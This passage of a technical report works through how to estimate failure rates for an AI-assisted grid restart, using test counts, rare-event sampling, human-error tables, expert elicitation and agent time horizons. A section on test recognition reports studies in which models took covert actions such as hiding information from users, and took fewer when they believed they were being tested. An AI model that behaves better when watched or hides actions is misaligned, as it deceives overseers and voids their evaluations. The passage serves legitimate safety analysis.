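The action's failure rate is at most p₁ + p₂ + p₃. That sum is largest when all the risk lies in the component with the fewest tests, so the limit for the whole action is 3 divided by the smallest of the three test counts. With 30,000 tests of each component, the limit is 1 in 10,000. Calculating a separate limit for each component and adding them would give a looser limit of 3 in 10,000. But 30,000 tests of the complete action would give the same 1 in 10,000 limit and also cover the connections between the components. When every component has to work, testing them separately may be more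 convenient, but it does not reduce the number of tests each one needs.

When one controller backs up another, so that either can close the breaker, the action fails only if both controllers fail. Its failure rate therefore cannot exceed the lower of the two controllers' rates, and 15,000 failure-free tests of each controller support the same upper limit as 30,000 failure-free tests of the pair.

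Testing the parts separately reduces the amount of testing most when the safeguards fail often enough to measure. Suppose the first AI gives 100,000 practice orders and makes 1,000 errors, of which the second AI misses 100. The testers mix those 100 with correct orders and show them to the human approver, who misses 10. Multiplying the three rates gives 1 in 10,000, although the approver has seen only a small part of the 100,000 orders. With 10 misses in 100, the approver's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 18%. That uncertainty alone means the final figure could be between about 0.5 and 1.8 in 10,000.

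Unlike a test of the whole system, this calculation relies on the event tree. Littlewood and Strigini warned that analysts often take such a model directly from the system's design and so leave out design errors, such as a way for orders to bypass the second AI.

### Estimating rare AI failures with fewer trials

Researchers can study rare failures in a language model with a shortcut that does not work for a breaker. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each at random according to probabilities. A researcher with access to the model can read these probabilities and use them to calculate the exact probability of any output. In importance sampling, researchers make a rare failure common in their tests, then use the probabilities to correct for the change.

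They create a modified model that fails more often, draw N outputs from it, and give each output a weight. If p(y) is the probability of output y in the original model and q(y) its probability in the modified one, the estimated failure rate is:

μ = (1/N) × Σ Φ(yᵢ) × p(yᵢ) / q(yᵢ)

Here Φ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. In the invented case below, the original model can fail in two ways, with a combined probability of 1 in 10,000.

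| | Failure A | Failure B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in the original model | 0.00004 | 0.00006 |
| Probability in a balanced modified model | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Weight of each failure | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Probability in a lopsided modified model | 0.2 | 0.000001 |
| Weight of each failure | 0.0002 | 60 |

About 200 of 1,000 outputs from the balanced model are failures, so the estimate is 200 × 0.0005 / 1,000 = 0.0001, which is correct. Its typical error is about 6%. Sampling the original model directly would take about 2.5 million outputs to be as accurate. The lopsided model also produces about 200 failures, but almost always of type A, so the estimate is usually 0.00004. If one type B failure appears, its weight of 60 pushes the estimate above 0.06, about 600 times too high. A modified model that fails often can still give a badly wrong estimate if it rarely fails in one of the ways the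 original does.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train the modified model to avoid this. They adjust a copy of the original model step by step, rewarding changes that bring it closer to the failure and penalising departures from the original's behaviour. They tested the method on 319 events in two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, with outputs of up to 50 tokens. The main events were the appearance of a particular token, because the researchers could calculate its true probability another way. For GPT-2 Small events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 10 million, 128 outputs per estimate were enough, on average, to put 95% of the estimates within a factor of about 15 of the true probability.

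That excludes training the modified model, which took 38,400 further outputs for each event. Even with training included, the method needed less than 1/800 of the computing time of direct sampling for events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million. But for a sequence of three common words that appeared about 2.6 times in 1,000 outputs, it needed almost 60 times as much computing time as direct sampling. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that the method can miss a route to failure that its training signal does not favour, and that the observed weights may not reveal this.

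Reichherzer and colleagues' method, ALE, compares a model's token probabilities before and after safety training, then reverses the change and exaggerates it until failures are frequent. In their main example, the model was supposed to compare two secret codes in a way that leaked no information through timing. With the reversed change exaggerated, 124 of 1,024 outputs contained the insecure comparison. The researchers use the token probabilities in those failures to calculate how quickly the logarithm of the failure rate is changing, and follow that slope back to estimate the original model's failure rate.

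Of 41 estimates compared with direct counts, for failure rates down to a few in 100,000, 37 were within a factor of three. The worst misses were about eight times too low and five times too high. Importance sampling on the same outputs did worse when the exaggerated model seldom produced the failures that mattered, and one of its estimates was only 1.3% of the direct count. All the tests used one model, Qwen3-8B, and short pieces of code. The method also needs access to two versions of the model, which a grid company that rents its AI over the internet would probably not have.

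Subset simulation breaks a rare failure into a series of less rare steps. If F₁, F₂ and so on are events that come progressively closer to failure, each contained in the one before, then:

P(failure) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(failure | the last step)

A failure with a probability of 1 in 100,000 can be split into five steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10. At each step, the computer generates new samples from the cases that have got that far. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this takes about 100,000 samples, compared with 10 million for direct sampling with a 10% error. The hard part is measuring how close a case is to failure. Engineers normally use a physical quantity, such as the load on a beam. SCARCE instead scores each case by how close its internal representation in a neural network is to those of known failures.

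With slightly altered images of handwritten digits, SCARCE estimated an average misclassification rate of about 0.40%, matching direct counts, while a standard version of subset simulation with a poorly set threshold gave 0.96%. The researchers then estimated how often users would get a language model to break its safety rules. Their estimates differed from the reference values by an average of 2.6%, but those values were uncertain by about 28%. The estimated rates were low partly because the researchers multiplied the success rate of automated attacks, 5% to 25%, by an assumed share of attackers among users, such as 1 in 1,000. Switching to a different style of attack raised the error to about 42% until they recalibrated the method with new examples.

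These methods mostly concern failures that arise by chance from a given prompt or attack. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead forecast how likely the worst prompt is to cause a failure when a model receives far more prompts than its developers tested. They estimate the chance that each test prompt produces the unwanted behaviour, look only at the highest values, and project how those values grow with the number of prompts. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a 10⁻⁸ chance of producing a failure, and the worst of 1,000 has a 10⁻⁶ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from −8 to −6. If it shrinks by a quarter with each further tenfold increase in prompts, the worst of 100,000 will have a chance of about 4 in 10,000. They found that such forecasts could predict the appearance of unwanted behaviour with up to 1,000 times as many prompts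 as they had tested. But the new prompts have to come from the same source as the old ones, so a forecast based on routine switching would not cover the unusual situations of a restart.

All of these methods require someone to specify the failure in advance. They could estimate how often the restart AI orders the connection of two out-of-step sections, because a program can detect that order, but not how often the AI does something harmful that nobody has thought to define.

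### Measuring the margin

Engineers can sometimes measure how close a system comes to failing without making it fail. The United States ran its last full nuclear test in 1992. Since then, its weapons laboratories have relied on tests of parts, data from old tests and computer simulations, which they combine in a framework called Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU).

For each quantity that matters to performance, analysts estimate the value it will take and the limit beyond which the system might not work. The distance between the two is the margin, M. The uncertainty, U, combines doubt about the value with doubt about the limit. If the ratio M/U is near or below 1, analysts need more evidence or a change to the system.

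The same calculation could apply to voltage in the grid example. Suppose simulations predict that voltage on a long line will peak at 106% of normal, and protective equipment disconnects the line at 110%. The margin is 4 percentage points. If the combined uncertainty is 2 points, the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 2.

To convert that ratio into a probability of failure for an event tree, analysts have to define what U represents. If the 2 points are one standard deviation of a normal distribution, the chance of exceeding the limit is about 2.3%. If they are two standard deviations, it is about 1 in 30,000. QMU also works better for voltage than for an AI's decisions, because a small change in the AI's input can turn a correct order into a wrong one, with no measurable range of nearly wrong orders in between.

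### Whether test results carry over

All these calculations assume that failure rates measured in tests also hold in the real operation (the transport assumption). A simulated grid may respond differently from a real one, as the longer black-start tests in the United States showed.

Littlewood and Strigini suggest a cautious way to include this doubt. The analyst estimates the chance that an assumption is true and treats the system as certain to fail if the assumption is false. Suppose 600,000 clean simulated orders support a 1-in-1,000 chance of failure for the restart, and the analyst is 99% sure that the simulation is accurate enough. The chance of failure is then 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01, or about 1.1%. Nearly all of it comes from doubt about the simulation, so more simulated tests would hardly reduce it.

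#### Changed inputs

A measured failure rate also depends on the mix of cases in the test. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a program that correctly identifies 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its overall accuracy would be 94% on a test with 900 cats and 100 dogs, 86% on one with 100 cats and 900 dogs, and 90.7% on one with the actual proportions of cats and dogs in Germany.

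Suppose the restart AI errs in 1 of 200 orders when it has complete data, but in 1 of 20 when some sensor readings are missing. If readings are missing in 10% of the test cases, the measured error rate will be just under 1%. If they are missing in half of the real cases, the true rate will be 2.75%. A planner who knows both error rates can correct for the new mix. Even with only the overall rate, the planner can conclude that the true rate is at most five times the measured one, because no type of case has become more than five times as common. No such limit exists if the real restart includes a type of case that the test did not.

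#### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Both models and people did better on transcripts of an AI agent carrying out a task, which is what a restart AI would do.

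Models can behave differently when they recognize a test. Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as hiding information from their users. In their tests, the rate of covert actions by one model, o3, fell from 13% to 0.4%. But they also found that models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were being tested, so the researchers could not rule out that this explained part of the improvement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

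This evidence comes mostly from tests of honesty and safety in general-purpose models, and it does not show that an AI would switch breakers more carefully in a drill. If an AI did take more care in drills, a clean record would be much weaker evidence. Suppose it recognised 90% of the practice orders as practice and took extra care with them. Only 3,000 of 30,000 clean orders would then show how it behaves when it believes the situation is real, and the upper limit on its failure rate would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Importance sampling would not help, because it estimates the failure rate for the same test prompts. A planner could get better evidence by having the AI propose orders during routine switching on the live grid, without carrying them out, although routine switching still differs from a restart.

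#### Agents that change between trials

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices and identifies eight assumptions behind them that AI agents weaken. One is that repeated trials are independent samples from a stable process. An agent's early choices affect its later ones, so a single unusual choice can change everything that follows. Another is that test evidence stays valid until someone changes the system. An agent with a lasting memory may change its behaviour without any update. The paper also questions whether tests of a component still describe it once it works with other agents.

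Dependence between trials can greatly reduce what a clean record shows. Suppose testers obtain 30,000 practice orders by running 300 situations 100 times each, and the AI always handles a given situation the same way. The repeats then add no information, so the test amounts to 300 trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100.

Richard and colleagues inferred these weaknesses mainly from published work and ran no experiments, so their study does not show how large the effects would be in a military system. The question already matters in practice, because in June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, in which AI agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. The department promised to test it rigorously. The researchers conclude that public evidence cannot support broad claims about how such systems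 will behave. They think narrower claims may be possible if testers define the missions a system may undertake, measure how much its behaviour varies between runs, and set conditions under which old test results expire. Those conditions could include a new version of the restart AI, a change to the network map, or a memory that has grown since the last test.

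## Failure rates from human-error data and expert judgement

When a step has no test results, analysts take failure rates from tables of human error or ask experts to estimate them. In the grid example, drills can show how often the human approver misses an error in practice orders, but nobody can test the approver in a real restart, hours into a blackout.

### Error tables for people

Human reliability analysis (HRA) estimates the probability that people will make particular errors. Most methods start with a nominal error probability, a typical figure for one kind of task. The analyst then multiplies it by factors for conditions such as time pressure, training, workload and display quality.

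*Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) sets out the best-known method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). According to training material from Idaho National Laboratory, the handbook's error probabilities come from reactor control rooms, weapons factories and chemical plants, supplemented by expert estimates. The analyst breaks a task into small steps and finds the closest match for each in the handbook's tables. The analyst then adjusts each probability for stress, type of task and experience, and for any earlier error that makes the next more likely. Finally, the analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path to failure and adds up the paths.

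THERP gives a person who checks someone else's routine tasks against written material a 1 in 10 chance of missing an error, the same as the figure for the human approver. Under a heavy workload, it multiplies a skilled operator's error probability by 2 if the task proceeds step by step and by 5 if the operator has to divide attention between several things. The approver would then miss 2 or 5 errors in 10, and the chance of a failed restart would rise from 2% to about 4% or 10%.

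THERP also gives an error factor for the uncertainty in each figure. The listed probability is the median. Multiplying the median by the error factor gives the 95th percentile, and dividing by it gives the 5th. The checker's error factor is 5, so the range around the listed 1 in 10 runs from 1 in 50 to 1 in 2.

### A simpler method, and the effect of time pressure

THERP takes a lot of work, so analysts have developed shorter methods. *Risk influence modelling* (Vatn, 2024) describes SPAR-H, which has only two nominal error probabilities: 1 in 100 for diagnosis, which includes checking, and 1 in 1,000 for carrying out an action. The analyst rates eight conditions and multiplies the nominal probability by a factor for each. CREAM pays more attention to how people think, but the analyst has to choose from more types of task.

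The approver's main job is diagnosis. If F is the product of the eight factors, the chance of missing an error is 0.01 × F. When three or more conditions are worse than normal, SPAR-H uses a different formula to keep the result below 1:

P = 0.01 × F / (0.01 × (F − 1) + 1)

The table applies this to the approver and leaves the other starting figures unchanged.

| Conditions for the approver | F | Chance of missing an error | Chance of a failed restart |
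|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, with enough time | 1 | 1 in 100 | 0.2% |
| Barely enough time | 10 | 1 in 10 | 2% |
| Barely enough time, high stress | 20 | 1 in 5 | 3.9% |
| The same, with a moderately complex task | 40 | 29% | 5.6% |
| The same, with a misleading display | 2,000 | 95% | 17% |

SPAR-H therefore supports the 1 in 10 figure only if the approver is short of time. If the approver has enough time, SPAR-H's figure is a tenth of THERP's figure for routine checking.

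"Barely enough" means about two-thirds of the time the task normally needs. If checking an order properly takes 30 seconds, allowing only 20 would save about 33 minutes over 200 orders. Under SPAR-H, it would also make a failed restart ten times as likely. No real operator's performance changes so abruptly, and an analyst who thought the check needed only 20 seconds would see no time pressure. SPAR-H also divides the estimated chance of failure by ten when there is extra time, but only if the operator has more than 30 minutes. Giving every order that long would add over four days to the restart.

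*The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* notes that the method's main documents do not clearly explain where the multipliers came from. The nominal figure has some outside support. In NRC records of simulator examinations, nuclear plant operators failed 45 of 4,071 critical tasks, or 1.1%. But the researchers did not examine whether operators would do as well in a real accident.

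### Predictions compared with real crews

NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study*, published in 2014, tested HRA methods against the performance of licensed reactor crews. Fourteen crews responded to simulated emergencies in Halden, Norway, and 13 teams of analysts predicted how likely crews were to fail at particular actions. The emergencies were a ruptured steam generator tube and a loss of feedwater to the generators, each in an easy and a hard version. The crews did not know the scenarios in advance, and the staff who analysed their performance had not seen the predictions.

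The conditions made a large difference. In the easy version of the tube rupture, every crew identified and isolated the damaged generator. In the hard version, some of the radiation readings that would have pointed to the generator were missing, and 7 of the 14 crews failed.

The analysts had received the same detailed descriptions, but their estimates for each action still differed by an average factor of about 100 for the tube ruptures and slightly more than 10 for the loss of feedwater, even after the highest and lowest were excluded.

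Many predictions were also too low for the hardest actions. One team, using a simplified version of THERP, estimated a 2.5% chance of failure for an action at which every crew failed. The team assumed that crews would understand the situation once they opened the right procedure. In the simulator, crews sometimes became so absorbed in following a procedure that they did not notice the water levels on their screens made no sense. A human approver working through a list of orders could overlook a wrong network map in the same way.

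No method was consistently cautious, so a planner cannot ensure a cautious estimate by choosing a particular one. Some predictions were too pessimistic. In the hard loss-of-feedwater scenario, 7 of 10 crews started emergency cooling later than they should have, but all seven still started it before the core would have been damaged. Most of the teams making predictions had expected that missing the first deadline would make a crew much more likely to miss the second.

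The study provides less evidence about rare errors. If all 14 crews succeed at an action, the true chance of failure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01% to 13%. Nearly all the predictions for the easier tube-rupture actions fell within such ranges, but many bad predictions would also have fallen within them.

A follow-up study in the United States had several teams use each method. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) reports that estimates from teams using the same method usually differed by a factor of about 10 or less, though SPAR-H gave less consistent results than the other methods. The teams had visited the plant and interviewed its staff, which may have helped. But many still underestimated the chance of failure on the hardest action, which all four crews failed. Much of the disagreement came from choices the methods left open,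 such as how long a step takes and whether to count on someone correcting an error.

### People who check an AI

Most HRA methods were made for operators in nuclear plant control rooms, many of which had dials and switches instead of screens. Idaho National Laboratory warns against applying the methods' figures to other work. At THERP's rates for routine repetitive tasks, a concert pianist playing the 3,996 critical keystrokes of one Mozart movement would make 12 to 40 mistakes.

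Checking an AI differs from the work on which the human-error tables are based. Vatn notes that automation can turn people into monitors, a role they perform poorly, and can leave them without the information they need to understand what the system is doing. A human colleague's mistakes, such as a skipped line or a wrong number, also tend to be recognizable, whereas an AI can give a wrong order with a fluent and plausible explanation.

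The human approver would also rarely see errors, because the second AI stops nine in ten of them. Only about 1 in 1,000 of the orders that reach the approver would be wrong, and in four restarts out of five, none would be. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, as researchers have found with weapons in luggage X-rays.

Radiology provides some measured rates. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was correct, about 80% of their answers were too. When it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists answered correctly only about 20% of the time, and the most experienced about 45%. Some of the wrong answers would have occurred without any AI, because radiologists also disagree about mammograms when working unaided.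 But the results suggest that a miss rate of 1 in 10 could be far too low for an approver who sees the AI's answer before forming a view. If the approver missed half of the errors that got past the second AI, the chance of a failed restart would be about 10%.

A planner can measure a particular approver's failure rate by planting wrong orders in drills. Airports do something similar when they insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. If 1 order in 1,000 is wrong, as in the restart, the approver has to review 100,000 orders to encounter 100 errors, which would take more than 800 hours at 30 seconds each. Planting errors more often shortens the drill, but it also keeps the approver more alert than a real restart would.

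HRA specialists are still improving their estimates of human error rates. The NRC bases its newer method on IDHEAS-DATA, a collection of results from operating records, simulators, laboratory experiments and expert judgement that includes work outside the nuclear industry.

AI agents have no accepted equivalent, but an analyst could build one in the same form. For example, the restart AI that errs in 1 of 200 orders with complete data and 1 of 20 with missing readings has a nominal rate of 1 in 200 and a multiplier of 10 for missing data. The multiplier might be quite different for another model, and a developer may replace a model within months. Human-error data stay usable for longer because people in 2026 make errors much as they did in 1980.

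### Asking experts

When no table fits, analysts ask people who know the work. An HRA method called ATHEANA gives experts a scale to start from. It sets the probability that operators get an action wrong at 0.5 for "likely", 0.1 for "infrequently", 0.01 for "unlikely" and 0.001 for "extremely unlikely". The experts estimate separately, explain their reasons, revise their figures and then try to agree.

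Face-to-face discussion can expose a misunderstanding, such as two experts picturing different failures, but it can also let one forceful member decide the result. The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, avoids this by keeping the answers anonymous. A coordinator collects everyone's estimates and reasons, sends round a summary and asks for new estimates, usually for two or three rounds. The estimates often converge, but that doesn't show that they have become more accurate.

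The mathematician Roger Cooke devised a way to give more weight to experts who have shown they can judge uncertainty. Besides the questions of interest, each expert answers calibration questions whose answers the analyst already knows. In the grid example, these might be about how many black-start units failed in past tests or how long earlier restarts took. For each question, the expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile.

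These three values divide the possible answers into four intervals. Over many questions, 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers should fall into them. If sᵢ is the share that actually falls into interval i and pᵢ the share that should, the mismatch is:

I = Σ sᵢ × ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

For N questions, the analyst compares 2 × N × I with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom to get the calibration score, which is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. A second score rewards narrow ranges, because an expert could otherwise look well calibrated by giving very wide ones. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a chosen limit.

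Suppose two engineers each answer 20 calibration questions.

| | Engineer A | Engineer B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in the four intervals | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 3, 8, 6, 3 |
| Calibration score | 1 | 0.09 |
| Score for narrow ranges | 1 | 2 |
| Share of the total weight | 84% | 16% |

Engineer B gave narrower ranges, but 6 of the 20 true answers fell outside them, when only 2 should have. If A's average estimate of the approver's miss rate is 1 in 10 and B's is 1 in 100, the weighted average is 8.6%. Equal weights would give 5.5%.

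Experts' calibration scores are useful only if skill on the calibration questions carries over to the real question. An engineer who knows a lot about past restarts may still know little about how an AI would handle the next one. There are few past AI operations to write calibration questions about, and the answers soon become outdated.

Touzet and colleagues recommend structured elicitation with calibration for AI risk, and include ways to do it on a larger scale among their research priorities. The resulting estimates often differ widely. In a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, after months of discussion, the median AI specialist still put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median forecaster with a strong record on other questions put it at 0.38%.

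### Language models as estimators

Experts' time is expensive, and a detailed risk model may need hundreds of estimates, so some researchers have used language models to simulate experts. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the non-profit SaferAI used both simulated experts and a Delphi study with human experts to estimate how an AI's scores on hacking tests would translate into more frequent or more successful attacks.

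A language model can answer every question in the same format and repeat the exercise whenever the evidence changes. But averaging ten answers from one model usually reduces error less than averaging ten estimates from independent experts. Suppose each estimate has an error factor of 10. If the experts' errors are independent, the geometric mean of their ten estimates has an error factor of only about 2. If the model's ten answers all share the same error, their geometric mean still has an error factor close to 10, however closely the answers agree. Human experts who have read the same papers also share errors, though usually less.

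Calibration questions are also harder to set for a language model, because its training data may contain the answers. The model would then score well by reproducing those answers, and the analyst would give it too much weight on questions that nobody has answered. Unpublished test results are a better source of questions. For the grid example, an analyst could use a company's black-start records if the company has never released them.

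### What an error factor of 10 does to a decision

Suppose experts estimate the chance that the restart AI will bypass both checks and make the restart fail. Their median estimate is 1 in 1,000, with an error factor of 10. A hardware lock that would make the bypass impossible costs $1 million, and a failed restart would cost $500 million. The planner expects to need the lock for one restart. All these figures are invented.

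| Estimate used | Chance of the bypass | Expected loss the lock prevents | Worth $1 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 1 in 10,000 | $50,000 | No |
| Median | 1 in 1,000 | $500,000 | No |
| Mean | 2.7 in 1,000 | $1.3 million | Yes |
| 95th percentile | 1 in 100 | $5 million | Yes |

The mean is higher than the median because the possible values extend much further above the median than below it. If the uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution, as THERP assumes, an error factor of 10 makes the mean about 2.7 times the median. A planner who wants to minimise the expected loss should use the mean and buy the lock, but would turn it down if given only the experts' median.

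Whether the range matters depends on the lock's price. At $10 million, the lock would not be worth buying even if the chance of a bypass were at the 95th percentile, and at $20,000 it would be worth buying even at the 5th. At $1 million, the lock pays for itself only if the chance of a bypass is above 2 in 1,000. The experts' distribution gives a 69% chance that it is lower, so the lock is probably not worth $1 million. The planner should still buy it at that price, unless an inexpensive test could first narrow the range.

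## Combining the steps of a long chain

Once each step has a failure rate, the analyst can combine them. Suppose an operation succeeds only if all n of its steps succeed, and each step fails with probability p regardless of what happened before. The chance that every step succeeds is then (1 − p)^n, so:

P(failure) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With the grid example's rate of 1 uncaught error in 10,000 actions, this gives a chance of failure of 1 − 0.9999^200, or 2.0%, for the whole restart. The table shows how that chance changes with the uncaught-error rate per action.

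| Wrong actions that reach the grid | Chance of a failed restart |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (no checks) | 87% |
| 1 in 1,000 (one check) | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 (both checks) | 2.0% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 1.0% |
| 1 in 200,000 | 0.1% |

As with any OR gate, simply adding the rates works for small totals but not for large ones: at 1 in 100, it would give a 200% chance of failure. Solving the formula for p gives the rate that a target allows:

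p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

To limit the chance of a failed restart to 1%, the planner needs a rate of about 1 in 20,000, half the rate in the starting figures.

Real steps differ in difficulty, so it is easier to work with the cumulative hazard, H, which is minus the natural logarithm of the chance of success. H adds up across independent steps, and the chance of failure is 1 − e^(−H). Suppose 190 routine actions each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing and 10 difficult ones each have a 1 in 1,000 chance. The routine actions contribute 0.0019 to H and the difficult ones 0.0100, for a 1.2% chance of failure. Making the routine actions perfect would lower this only to 1.0%, while making the difficult ones ten times as reliable would lower it to 0.3%.

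### Errors that can be undone

The formula assumes that any error makes the whole operation fail, but an operator who sees the voltage climb after a wrong order may be able to reverse it in time. If people notice and undo a share r of the errors, the rate of uncorrected errors per step falls from p to p × (1 − r). Undoing 80% of the wrong actions that reach the grid would cut the chance of a failed restart from 2% to 0.4%.

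Some errors cause damage immediately. For example, an order that connects two out-of-step sections can wreck a generator. If 30% of wrong actions were like this, the chance of failure would be at least 0.6%, however quickly the operators reversed the others.

A checkpoint limits how much work an error destroys. It is a point in the chain after which a later failure does not erase the progress made. Suppose 1 action in 100 fails, and the only harm is that the crew has to go back to the last checkpoint. The average number of actions needed to complete a section of m actions is:

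((1 − p)^(−m) − 1) / p

With no checkpoints, the crew would need 646 actions on average to complete all 200 in a row. A checkpoint after every 20 actions would reduce this to 223, and one after every action would reduce it to 202. The calculation assumes that the crew notices each failure immediately. An unnoticed error can pass through a checkpoint and spoil later work.

Grid operators can create something like checkpoints by restoring several separate sections and joining them later, so that if one collapses, the others keep running. This would not change the 2% in the grid example, which counts any collapse as a failure. It would change the estimate if a planner counted only restarts that never finish.

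### The constant-hazard model

For many AI tasks, nobody knows how many steps there are or how often each one fails. The evaluation organisation METR measures tasks by the time a skilled person needs for them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives each AI a 50% time horizon, the length of task at which a curve fitted to its results predicts success half the time. The horizon describes how difficult a task the AI can manage, not how long the AI works. AI agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do.

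Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for why success falls as tasks get longer. Perhaps an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. The 50% horizon, T₅₀, is then the agent's half-life, and its chance of completing a task of length t is:

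S(t) = 0.5^(t / T₅₀)

This is the compounding formula with minutes of human work in place of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The longest task an agent can complete with a success rate of q is:

T_q = T₅₀ × ln(q) / ln(0.5)

The formula fitted the early data fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, from which the formula gives an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's estimate of the 80% horizon was 15 minutes, and Ord considered the difference within the margin of error.

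Horizons have grown greatly since then. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that public models reach 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. For a success rate of 99%, the formula multiplies the 50% horizon by 0.0145, which gives about 23 minutes. So an AI with an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert more than three working days would still fail at 1 in 100 tasks that take an expert 23 minutes.

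### Why the 23 minutes is an extrapolation

Nobody has measured that 99% horizon. METR does not report one, because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. For example, if the scoring program wrongly rejected every answer to 1 task in 100, a perfect agent would score only 99%.

The result also depends heavily on the shape of the curve. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew his assumption of a constant hazard after seeing a new analysis of METR's data. The analysis used a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, k:

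S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the time scale. If k is 1, the hazard is constant. If k is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, so an agent does better on long tasks than the constant-hazard model predicts and worse on short ones. Ord reports that most agents had a k of about 0.6, while Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites a range of 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models. These values would change the 99% horizon considerably:

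| Value of k | 99% horizon if the 50% horizon is 27 hours |
|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 23 minutes |
| 0.9 | 15 minutes |
| 0.6 | 1.4 minutes |

The log-logistic curve, which METR used, fitted the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, but Ord notes that it gave 99% horizons about 20 times as long. He concludes that horizons at this level of reliability are "deeply uncertain".

The time a human needs for a task is also a poor measure of its difficulty for an AI when tasks are about this length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used results from 228 tasks and 26 AIs to estimate how difficulty for an AI rises with human time. They estimated that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A slight change in an AI's estimated reliability could therefore move its 99% horizon from one end of that range to the other.

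The human times are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous forum author, calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error of that size, the 23 minutes could be anywhere from about 10 to 54 minutes, even if the hazard is constant. The speed at which horizons double was much more robust, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

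METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the planner can't apply any of these figures directly to a grid restart. A restart also may not count as one long task, since METR treats 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. If the restart AI can choose each order from the current state of the grid alone, its 200 orders resemble those separate problems, and the error rate per order is more useful than a time horizon. But if each order depends on what the AI learned from earlier ones, the planner needs evidence from complete runs.

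### Does the hazard really fall?

A falling hazard would help long operations, because an AI that got through the first hour would be less likely to fail in the next. But the curves can look the same even when the hazard does not fall within any task.

Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of success per hour of human work, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. Within each task, the hazard is constant. The agent completes 50% of the one-hour tasks. It completes 81% of the easy two-hour tasks and 1% of the hard ones, or 41% overall, while the same constant hazard for all tasks would give 25%. The overall hazard appears to fall because most hard tasks fail early, so the tasks still in progress are mostly easy.

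In METR's data, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon of a little over two hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A planner may therefore learn little about a particular operation from an average success rate, because the operation could belong to any of the three groups.

Zhao proves that a Weibull curve with k below 1 is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. Repeated runs of the same task help distinguish these cases, because they show how much of the variation comes from differences between tasks. Zhao finds no evidence in METR's repeated runs that the hazard falls within tasks, and some evidence that it rises for several leading models.

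That reading assumes that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short task. Zhao tested this with chains of simple arithmetic in which each answer fed into the next calculation. Qwen3-8B attempted each of 100 chains eight times as a 24-step task and eight times as the first half of a 48-step task. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 short runs, but in only 573 of 800 long runs. If the errors were independent, the error rate per step would have risen from about 0.6% to 1.4% on identical calculations. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop in accuracy when the length rose from 48 to 96 steps.

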